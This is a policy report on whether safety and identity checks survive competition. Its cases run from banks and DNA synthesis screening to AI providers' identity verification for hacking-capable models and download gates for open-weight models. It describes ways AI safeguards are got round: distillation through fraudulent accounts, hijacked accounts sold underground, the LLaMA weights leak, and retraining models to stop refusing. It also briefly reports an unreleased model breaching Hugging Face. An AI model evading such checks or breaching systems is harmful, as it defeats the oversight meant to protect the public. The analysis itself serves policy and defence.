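### Strict companies with no legal duty

Walmart's policy is easy to explain, since few gun buyers face an extra wait and guns are a small part of its sales. Google's decision to verify all its advertisers is harder to explain, because Meta faced similar incentives and decided against it.

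A company can also lose its own reasons for keeping a check. The Milwaukee dealer Badger Guns stopped selling cheap handguns after bad publicity, but the number of its guns reaching criminals rose again after Congress restricted the tracing data behind that publicity. Smith & Wesson lost about half its sales over an agreement that would have delayed few buyers. How many customers a company loses over a check therefore depends partly on what they think the check stands for.

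### Legal duties that achieved little

A rule that covers the main competitors is not enough to make a check last. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s covers the largest platforms, yet half of the children who still had accounts said a platform hadn't asked them to prove their age. The platforms run the age checks themselves and lose users if they run them well.

Even a huge fine may not be enough to make a check work. Nigeria fined the mobile operator MTN about $1,000 for each improperly registered SIM card, but operators were still collecting fingerprints without comparing them with a national database. Pakistan got better records by using its database to determine whether a fingerprint matched.

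Taiwan seems to be an exception to the second condition, because Meta checks advertisers there itself and earns money from their ads. Ads are public, though, so the government could find violations without seeing Meta's records, and it threatened a fine for every unverified scam ad. An independent decision probably matters most where outsiders can't see the result, as with a bank account.

American age-verification laws are a partial exception to the first condition, because viewing of adult sites fell by about a tenth even though two of the largest sites ignored the laws.

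### Explanations other than competition

Some checks failed because companies grew faster than their staff could manage, as with Monzo's delay in joining a fraud database and Starling's incomplete sanctions screening. But competition gives banks a reason to grow that fast, so rapid growth and competition overlap as explanations.

Other checks may have been worth removing. Mexico repealed its first SIM register after the register failed to help investigators. Every operator had the same duty, so pressure from laxer rivals probably did not cause the repeal. Monzo had some grounds for dropping its address check, but it also advertised that it had no such check, so its case is less clear.

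Some checks were rejected because of privacy or principle, not competition. Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a second, biometric register, and Wikipedia chose to keep unregistered editing.

Regulators may also have tolerated weak checks because they wanted more competition. The FCA restricted Monzo's business more than two and a half years after warning it. It might have waited because it wanted new banks to succeed, or it might just have been slow. Comparing how quickly the FCA acted against old and new banks with similar faults would help show which explanation is right.

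The New York emissions tests are the best evidence that competition itself weakens checks. Pass rates rose with the number of nearby rivals, except at fleet garages, which had no customers to lose. None of the other explanations predicts that difference. The study of the shale boom isolates the effect of a bank's profits, and the study of adult websites measures where users went, but neither shows why a company weakened a check. Meta's internal documents show that revenue mattered but contain little about rivals.

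These cases are hand-picked, and few of the studies behind them identify a cause. Fines and leaked documents also draw attention to weak checks. Researchers may never study a check that works for decades without drawing notice. The sample may therefore make safety checks look more fragile than they are.

### The California effect

Competition can also spread strict rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California's large market. Once they had paid for the design, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and some reason to want their rivals to face them.

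This works best when the market is too valuable to leave, the rule applies to everything sold there wherever the seller is based, and running strict and lax versions side by side would be expensive. Onboarding friction often fails the last condition because a website can show a different signup page to each country, which is much less expensive than redesigning an engine. Pornhub blocks visitors state by state, and Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

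There are exceptions even online, such as the websites that use age-verification services in New York although no law requires it. Their owners may have found it simpler to run a single version of their site, or may have expected New York to pass a law later.

### A different case: DNA made to order

The three conditions come from the cases they are meant to explain, so we should expect them to fit. DNA synthesis is a fairer test. A researcher sends a company a genetic sequence online, and the company makes the DNA and mails it back. Nearly all customers have harmless purposes, but somebody could order genetic material from a dangerous virus. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. If an order raises concerns, they also ask why the customer needs it.

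*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the screening of DNA orders began. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen orders, and it agreed to test new screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their practices and lobby for regulation they considered sensible. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

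In 2009 a German-led industry group was finishing a code that would have human experts examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check against a fixed list of sequences, faster and cheaper but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that the automated check was weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. The two-provider example suggests that the cheaper check should have won.

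Two months later, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review. The companies had proposed the weaker check in public, so outsiders could compare it with existing practice. One misused order could also have brought scandal and strict laws on the whole industry. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found widespread compliance. The IGSC updated its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024.

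### What screening costs

Checking the customer costs much more than checking the sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of £0.95 per order for the customer and £0.10 for the sequence, rising to £73 and £0.53 for orders that the sequence check flags. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that suppliers gave a higher overall figure of about $15 per order under the 2010 guidance, partly because they needed somebody with a doctorate to interpret the results.

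The cost of screening stayed roughly flat while DNA got cheaper, so screening took up a growing share of suppliers' costs. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* warned in 2017 that companies that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. It attributed most of the cost of sequence screening to ambiguous orders, which a highly trained person had to judge.

AI could reverse this trend. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and two human experts the profiles of 41 researchers, each with a simulated order for a sensitive sequence. The models and experts had to verify each customer's employer and email domain, search sanctions lists and find relevant earlier research. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly decided whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the experts. With a human still deciding whether to ship, the AI-assisted check cost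 $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts a typical order for gene-length DNA at $70 to $210. The manual check would add 7% to 20% to that price, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%. The saving may be smaller for difficult orders, because the study left out the cost of writing to customers for more information. One of the two experts builds compliance software for DNA suppliers, so he may benefit if they automate.

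### Who stays outside

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it. The paper attributes much of the gap to cost and to countries having no policy, more than to active opposition. It also argues that lax suppliers can attract customers with lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork, but it infers this from incentives and does not count customers who switched.

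IFP's report adds that suppliers see little private benefit in screening. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without good records. Social networks are in a similar position with fake accounts, which mostly harm outsiders.

Even the checks that IGSC members run voluntarily may be weak. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious customer ordered material that should have raised concerns, and most suppliers, including most of the IGSC members tested, shipped it. IFP notes that experts disputed the test's methods, but says that unpublished studies also found screening inadequate. The industry kept screening for years while outsiders had little idea how well it worked.

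Making screening visible has a drawback. IFP opposes publishing a list of suppliers that screen, because it would help criminals find the others. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and IFP reports that thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars did. The third condition therefore needs to be qualified so that inspectors can see whether a check works without criminals being able to see it too.

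IFP also describes a model of an attacker who chooses a supplier and may try again after a refusal. In this model, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only once more than 50% to 60% of all suppliers screen. These figures depend on assumed probabilities of deterrence and arrest. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the report and helped build the model.

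DNA screening matches the list on coverage, since a voluntary check left most suppliers outside. But members made their written standards stricter as screening took a larger share of their costs, whereas the list suggests they would give up screening. Shared reputation and the prospect of regulation seem to have mattered more to them than the four cases would suggest.

### The law in 2026

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a national screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The policy will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. It replaces a 2024 framework that let suppliers vouch for themselves, and takes full effect in October 2027.

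The policy meets the second and third conditions better than voluntary screening did. Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and the operators of that software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. NIST will also test suppliers with simulated attacks. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories without going through a commercial supplier.

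The policy does worse on the first condition because it leaves out privately funded buyers. They carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, which campaigns for a wider law, says the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

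Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. The Senate bill would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). A company that already pays for screening has an interest in making it mandatory, because its rivals would then have to pay for it too.

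Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that a screening mandate could entrench large companies because they can comply more easily. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, are less worried, partly because suppliers can now use free screening software. They cite a British estimate that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends on guesses about how likely an attack is.

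The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* points out that a national mandate may send customers to cheaper foreign suppliers. A rule about what buyers may purchase avoids this because foreign suppliers must meet it too. IFP's researchers spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

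That is the California effect on a small scale. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world DNA purchases at 30% to 40%, and think that rules for access to this market could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. But their estimate assumes that the rules cover the whole American market. The November policy covers only federally funded buyers, so a supplier could still screen their orders without screening those of other American buyers.

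## Are identity checks on AI model access holding?

Identity checks are holding at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2025, both companies have made them stricter for the models that are best at hacking, though they still ask for little proof of identity for most other uses. Competition has probably weakened these checks less than those in banking or social media because customers who pass the strictest checks get a more useful model, and those who fail can usually keep ordinary access.

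### What a provider can control

Every API request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can still act after signup, whereas a gun dealer can do little once a customer has left with a rifle. Suppose a security tester wants a model's help breaking into her own company's server to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The provider can verify that she works there, limit what the model will do for her, monitor her requests and cut her off if she targets somebody else's server.

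Knowing who she is also makes it harder for her to return under a new account, as two banned Monzo customers did.

To monitor customers, a provider also has to keep their data and sometimes have staff read it, which can limit sales. Anthropic gave up some sales on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, to keep this control in its scheme for security professionals. The scheme's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, explains that Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged requests, so Anthropic admits only the few Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from its data rules.

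Signup steps range from trivial to demanding:

- an email address or a code sent to a phone
- a paid plan
- a description of the intended work, which staff may review
- a government photo ID, often with a live selfie, or a company's registration documents
- signed promises about how the customer will use the model and protect the account
- a hardware security key, a small device that the customer plugs in or taps to sign in

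A hardware key holds a secret that nobody can copy, so a criminal who tricks a customer into revealing a password still can't sign in with the password alone. The key protects the account of a customer the provider already trusts, but it doesn't show whether the provider was right to trust them.

### From a waiting list to a passport

OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers in 2020 but required them to apply and wait for approval. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021. After that, developers only had to give an email address, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021).

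OpenAI (2021) said that progress on safeguards had allowed it to drop its waiting list. It had trained models that followed instructions better, offered developers a free content filter and reviewed their applications before the public could use them. This moved much of the scrutiny from signup to a later stage, which may have been an improvement, because a developer who is only experimenting can do little damage compared with one who launches a product for thousands of people. But OpenAI published no misuse figures with the announcement, so it's hard to tell whether the new controls prevented misuse as well as the waiting list had. OpenAI also wanted more developers to build on its models, and the waiting list kept them away.

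Checks at signup returned in April 2025, when OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models. Verification required a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI said it added the check because a "small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules.

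OpenAI has since widened the check. Its *API Organization Verification* states that certain products, features and models may require proof of identity, business documents or both. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and the document does not mention being able to verify again after 90 days. Those who fail verification keep their existing access.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the 2025 check was a "baby step" and could give a false sense of security. She thought providers also needed to monitor each account for abnormal behaviour, since criminals can take over accounts that honest people have verified.

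### OpenAI's trusted access for security work

Hacking is hard for AI providers to police because attackers and defenders make the same requests. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer fixing a product or from a thief who has copied its code. Refusing all such requests would keep the model from helping the thief but make it useless to the programmer.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refuse fewer requests from people who pass an identity check. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce friction for defenders. It also predicts that models capable of hacking, including open-weight ones, will soon be available from many providers.

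By April the members included Bank of America, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also gave American and British government institutes a specialised model to test its abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows what verified users can get from its models that others can't. OpenAI asked for a program that exploits a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined and offered to help detect the flaw instead. With trusted access, it wrote a working demonstration but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built a tool to run the exploit against a live website.

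In August OpenAI renamed the levels. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work with general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security testing. When OpenAI tested advanced requests, such as getting around a login system, Blue approval made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)).

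OpenAI tightened its account rules in steps. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security, but OpenAI still accepted software passkeys, sign-in secrets stored on an ordinary phone or computer. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a hardware key, though existing members had until 1 October to comply. OpenAI also requires a paid plan. Anybody who turns off the protection can lose approval and have to verify their identity again. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't meet the rule return to ordinary access but keep ChatGPT.

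OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process, apologised and asked them to apply again. It didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the checks.

OpenAI's strongest models also have controls beyond identity checks. In August the company concluded that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Members of Daybreak Blue can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. They need Red access to get fewer refusals, although OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue members too.

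### Anthropic's checks and the Mythos models

In October 2024, well before OpenAI's programme began, Anthropic described plans for a similar system that would adjust safeguards for selected customers after checking how trustworthy they were and whether their work was beneficial.

In spring 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. The requirement applied only to certain capabilities, although TechRadar reported that people would need identification "in order to use the service". Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout for "a few use cases", including routine checks on the integrity of its platform.

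The company was much more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered a major advance. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model partly replaced the restriction on who could sign up.

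Security professionals who found the filters too strict could apply for an exemption, at first through a short form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. In July Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. By October it had replaced the single level of access with three, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and was aiming for seven business days. The longer wait could be due to more careful reviews or a longer queue.

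Applicants must now confirm that they meet security requirements, which are stricter at higher access levels. Defense members have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant sign-in method and stop using API keys, the long passwords that software uses to reach a model. Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it can't confirm what the organisation does, or if a government might force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every applicant for Specialized access in depth with the US government, although Project Glasswing members keep their approval for current models.

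These rules are stricter than the April form, but they let more people in. An independent researcher on a paid plan can apply for Defense access and use Claude Mythos 5.1, whereas in April only selected organisations could use a Mythos model.

### Where friction rose and where it fell

| Type of access | Earlier check | Check in autumn 2026 | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, ordinary API** | Waiting list (2020), then an email address (2021) | ID or business documents for certain models and features | Fell, then partly returned |
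| **OpenAI, defensive security work** | Identity check (February 2026) | Identity check, paid plan and hardware key for individuals | Rose |
| **OpenAI, most permissive security models** | Limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure (May 2026) | Approved individuals and organisations, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | More people can apply, but they must do more |
| **Anthropic, ordinary use** | No general ID check | ID in a few cases | Rose slightly |
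| **Anthropic, security work** | Short application form (April 2026) | Identity check and security requirements, with three levels | Rose |
| **Anthropic, Mythos models** | Selected organisations only (April 2026) | Verified individuals on paid plans can apply | Fell |

The Mythos models are the main exception to the tightening. A provider may give a few customers access to a new model, then admit more once its safeguards improve or rivals catch up. The check on any one model can therefore weaken even while the provider's strictest check gets stricter.

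### Why did the checks tighten despite rivalry?

One possible reason is that the companies were protecting themselves from being copied. A competitor can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic bases these attributions on its own technical records, with some corroboration from other companies.

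Copying gives a provider a self-interested reason to check identities, as fraud losses do in the two-provider example. A phone code would hardly slow a copier down, since verifying 24,000 accounts at 26 cents each would cost about $6,200. If each person can verify only one account, the copier needs 24,000 people with genuine documents, or a way to forge the documents. Anthropic responded to the campaigns by tightening verification for students, start-ups and security researchers, whose accounts fraudsters had exploited most often.

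OpenAI introduced its 2025 identity check about three months after Bloomberg reported that Microsoft researchers had seen people believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* described blocking malicious developers, including those from hostile countries, as one likely purpose of the check.

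But copying doesn't explain the hardware keys very well. According to Anthropic, the copiers mostly wanted general skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use, which ordinary access already offers. The strictest checks control who is exempt from safeguards against hacking.

Government pressure better explains some of the later changes, because a company that might lose permission to sell a model has a strong reason to know who is using it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US government early access to top models. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

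The hardware-key rule and Anthropic's joint reviews with the government both followed these events. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passkeys, reports that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries at the same time. But these events can't have caused OpenAI's first identity check, its trusted-access programme or Project Glasswing, which all began before June 2026. Informal pressure may have started earlier, since OpenAI said in May that conversations with federal and state security officials had informed its approach.

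The companies may also have been far enough ahead to risk losing some customers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A bank that wanted the best available tool had little choice but to accept Anthropic's terms. About six months later, Anthropic opened a newer Mythos model to verified individuals, which could reflect either a smaller lead or better safeguards.

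OpenAI introduced a check even though it expected many capable rivals soon, which counts against this explanation. But its closest rival, Anthropic, introduced one too, so a security tester who leaves OpenAI to avoid showing a passport will probably have to show one to Anthropic for similar access.

None of these explanations accounts for why customers volunteer for trusted access, which is its most unusual feature. The provider adds a filter that refuses many security requests, then offers an identity check as a way past it. Suppose 50 of a provider's customers do security work and would leave if the model kept refusing. If 40 of them verify themselves and stay, at $50 each, the check preserves $2,000 in revenue that the filter alone would have lost, so offering verification can help the provider compete.

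An AI provider also loses less business than a bank does when an applicant fails an identity check. Someone OpenAI rejects for Daybreak can still pay for ChatGPT, whereas a rejected bank applicant goes elsewhere. Few of the provider's customers need the special access anyway.

This also changes where competition is likely to do damage. A rival could attract security workers by weakening its filter for everyone, so that nobody needs to verify their identity. Or a provider could keep its identity check but approve almost anyone, including people whose work it hasn't examined. The provider earns money from the people it approves, so it has the same conflict of interest as a mobile operator or a garage. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give approval rates in their descriptions of these programmes, so outsiders would find it hard to detect gradual loosening.

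Even when an identity check stays in place, it may not keep everyone out. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how criminals sell access through hijacked accounts and fake signups.

### What the safety frameworks allow if rivals are laxer

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle their models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both include provisions about competitors.

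OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements under an April 2025 clause in its Preparedness Framework if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

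Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause. Critics have reason to worry, because every competitor now knows in advance that OpenAI might respond to lax safeguards by relaxing its own. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, since outsiders could see the change and challenge OpenAI's reasons for it. The condition about overall risk is much easier to satisfy. If dangerous customers can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI could argue that serving them too adds little harm. This argument holds in the two-provider example, but it is weaker if OpenAI's model is better than the rival's or if some dangerous people don't bother to switch.

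The wording may have changed since. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, after finding that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability and after another unreleased model breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

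Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, had no such escape clause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

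Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

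Three commitments depend on what competitors do:

- **A clear lead.** If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Careful rivals.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
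- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

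Anthropic's commitment about careful rivals resembles the case of the two providers that each do best by copying the other. It could keep an industry strict once every company is strict, but one lax competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also needs to know what its competitors are doing, and it admits that it often won't. Signup checks are easier to observe than most protections, because anyone can try to open an account and see which documents the provider demands. It is harder to see how carefully staff examine those documents.

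Anthropic's policy protects identity checks more than the dropped promise might suggest. For models that could help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to keep its filters and its access controls for trusted users whatever its competitors do. It says the details may change but the protection will be at least as strong. But the policy is voluntary, Anthropic's board can amend it, and the company has revised it four times since February.

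### Should the law require KYC?

The research paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes requiring companies that rent out the computing power needed to train AI models to run KYC checks on their customers. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, and providers would have to identify customers who exceed it, keep records and report the high-risk ones. The government would need staff who could run and enforce the scheme, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

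The scheme has a practical advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time but can't take back a chip it has sold. It would also close a gap in export controls, which a foreign developer can otherwise avoid by renting chips instead of buying them.

But the law covers people who build powerful models, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks cover people who use them. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs very little computing power, far below the law's threshold. To reach that person, the law would have to apply to model providers as well. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their current checks mostly as a way to enforce their own rules, although Anthropic also mentions legal obligations.

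A law for model providers would have to cover foreign ones too, and it would be hard to enforce against someone running an open-weight model at home. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government involve a party that earns nothing from the sale, but they apply only to Anthropic's highest level of access. Extending such reviews to every API customer would be slow and expensive. A more realistic law might apply only to the most dangerous capabilities and let regulators test providers with fictitious applicants, as the new American policy on DNA orders does for suppliers.

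Voluntary identity checks already raise objections that would apply to compulsory ones, including privacy. When Anthropic introduced its check, some Claude users worried about what would happen to their documents. Its verification partner, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train models. Anthropic can still view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, and may be legally required to disclose them. People ask AI models about their health, politics and employers, so a record linking their questions to a passport could reveal more than a SIM register.

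Identity checks are most burdensome for customers who use models through software. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that companies will have to buy keys, send them to staff and replace lost ones. A person may also have to tap a key before an automated process can run, which is awkward in an emergency. OpenAI makes individual members who use a recovery code wait 48 hours, and those who lose every key and code may lose their account for good.

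Some people can't pass the checks at all. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't accept digital identity cards. Forrester notes that hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries and difficult to use for people with limited dexterity or vision. On the day the rule began, Yubico (2026), which makes the keys, extended its offer for OpenAI customers to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico, but this helps only people in countries where OpenAI will verify them.

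Excluding people can also make software less safe, because the person shut out may be the one who would have fixed a flaw. A volunteer who maintains widely used software in a country OpenAI doesn't serve can't get the same help as a large American bank, although attackers can target both. Forrester suggests software passkeys combined with continuous checks on account activity as a more convenient alternative to hardware keys. This would make access easier for people already approved, but it wouldn't help those whose country or documents the provider doesn't accept.

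## Can a check on downloading open-weight models work?

A download check can record who took the first copies of an open-weight model, but it rarely keeps a determined person from getting one. In 2023 Meta reviewed each application to download its first LLaMA model, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week. The two leading open-weight models of late 2026 have licences but apparently no check on who downloads them. Access depends on whether the developer releases the weights. Open-weight models have recently taken roughly two to six months to match the best closed model, after which people can use that level of ability without passing an identity check.

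### Why a download differs from an account

An API provider can monitor a customer and close her account, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once the customer has downloaded the weights. She can run the model on her own computers, retrain it to stop refusing requests and give copies to other people. The developer can therefore screen her only before she has done anything with the model.

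The check also gets weaker as more people pass it. If each approved person has a probability *p* of leaking the model, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each approved person independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the model's weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 1,000 approved people and 99% with 5,000. A developer that approves one leaker in effect gives everybody access, whereas a bank that wrongly accepts one money launderer has only that launderer to deal with.

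### How gates work on Hugging Face

Developers publish most open-weight models on the hosting site Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a new model has no gate unless its developer turns on access requests. People who want a gated model must share their username and email address with the developer, who can ask further questions.

Approval is automatic by default, so people get access as soon as they share their details, which screens nobody out. The developer gets a list of contacts and a record that each person accepted the licence, but the record may identify a person only by a free email address.

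With manual approval, the developer decides on each request. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so ten engineers at one company need ten approvals. Hugging Face says gates are commonly used to give early access to research models before a wider release, which means developers often intend the gates to be temporary.

Manual gates do turn people away. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China asks Meta to reconsider after it refused access to SAM 3, an image model. The user wanted it for robotics research and doesn't mention being given a reason. Meta also approved someone for Llama 3.3 on its own site but refused the same person on Hugging Face. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone replied that Meta's employees made these decisions and suggested using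 another available model.

### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and Meta said it would approve them case by case, according to CyberScoop. Other companies kept comparable models on their own computers, but Meta let approved researchers download the weights, saying this would help them make such models more robust.

In early March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The model then spread by torrent, a method in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. One person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page for the LLaMA code.

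That June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. They said its vetting appeared to have been minimal and the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but with many approved researchers it probably wouldn't have prevented one. Copies are still easy to find. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) links to a copy of LLaMA on Hugging Face under an account called "huggyllama" instead of Meta's.

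Meta still required approval to download later versions of Llama but stopped reserving them for researchers. It released Llama 2 in July 2023. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users to fill in a form, accept the licence and expect approval within one working day. Meta's *Getting the models* describes a similar form, with a review of up to a few days. By then the main purpose of the approval step seems to have been getting people to accept the licence.

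### What the leading developers require now

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo led the American ones. Neither appears to require a check before download. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes Ergo's weights as free to download under Amazon's own fairly generous licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page also lists a custom licence.

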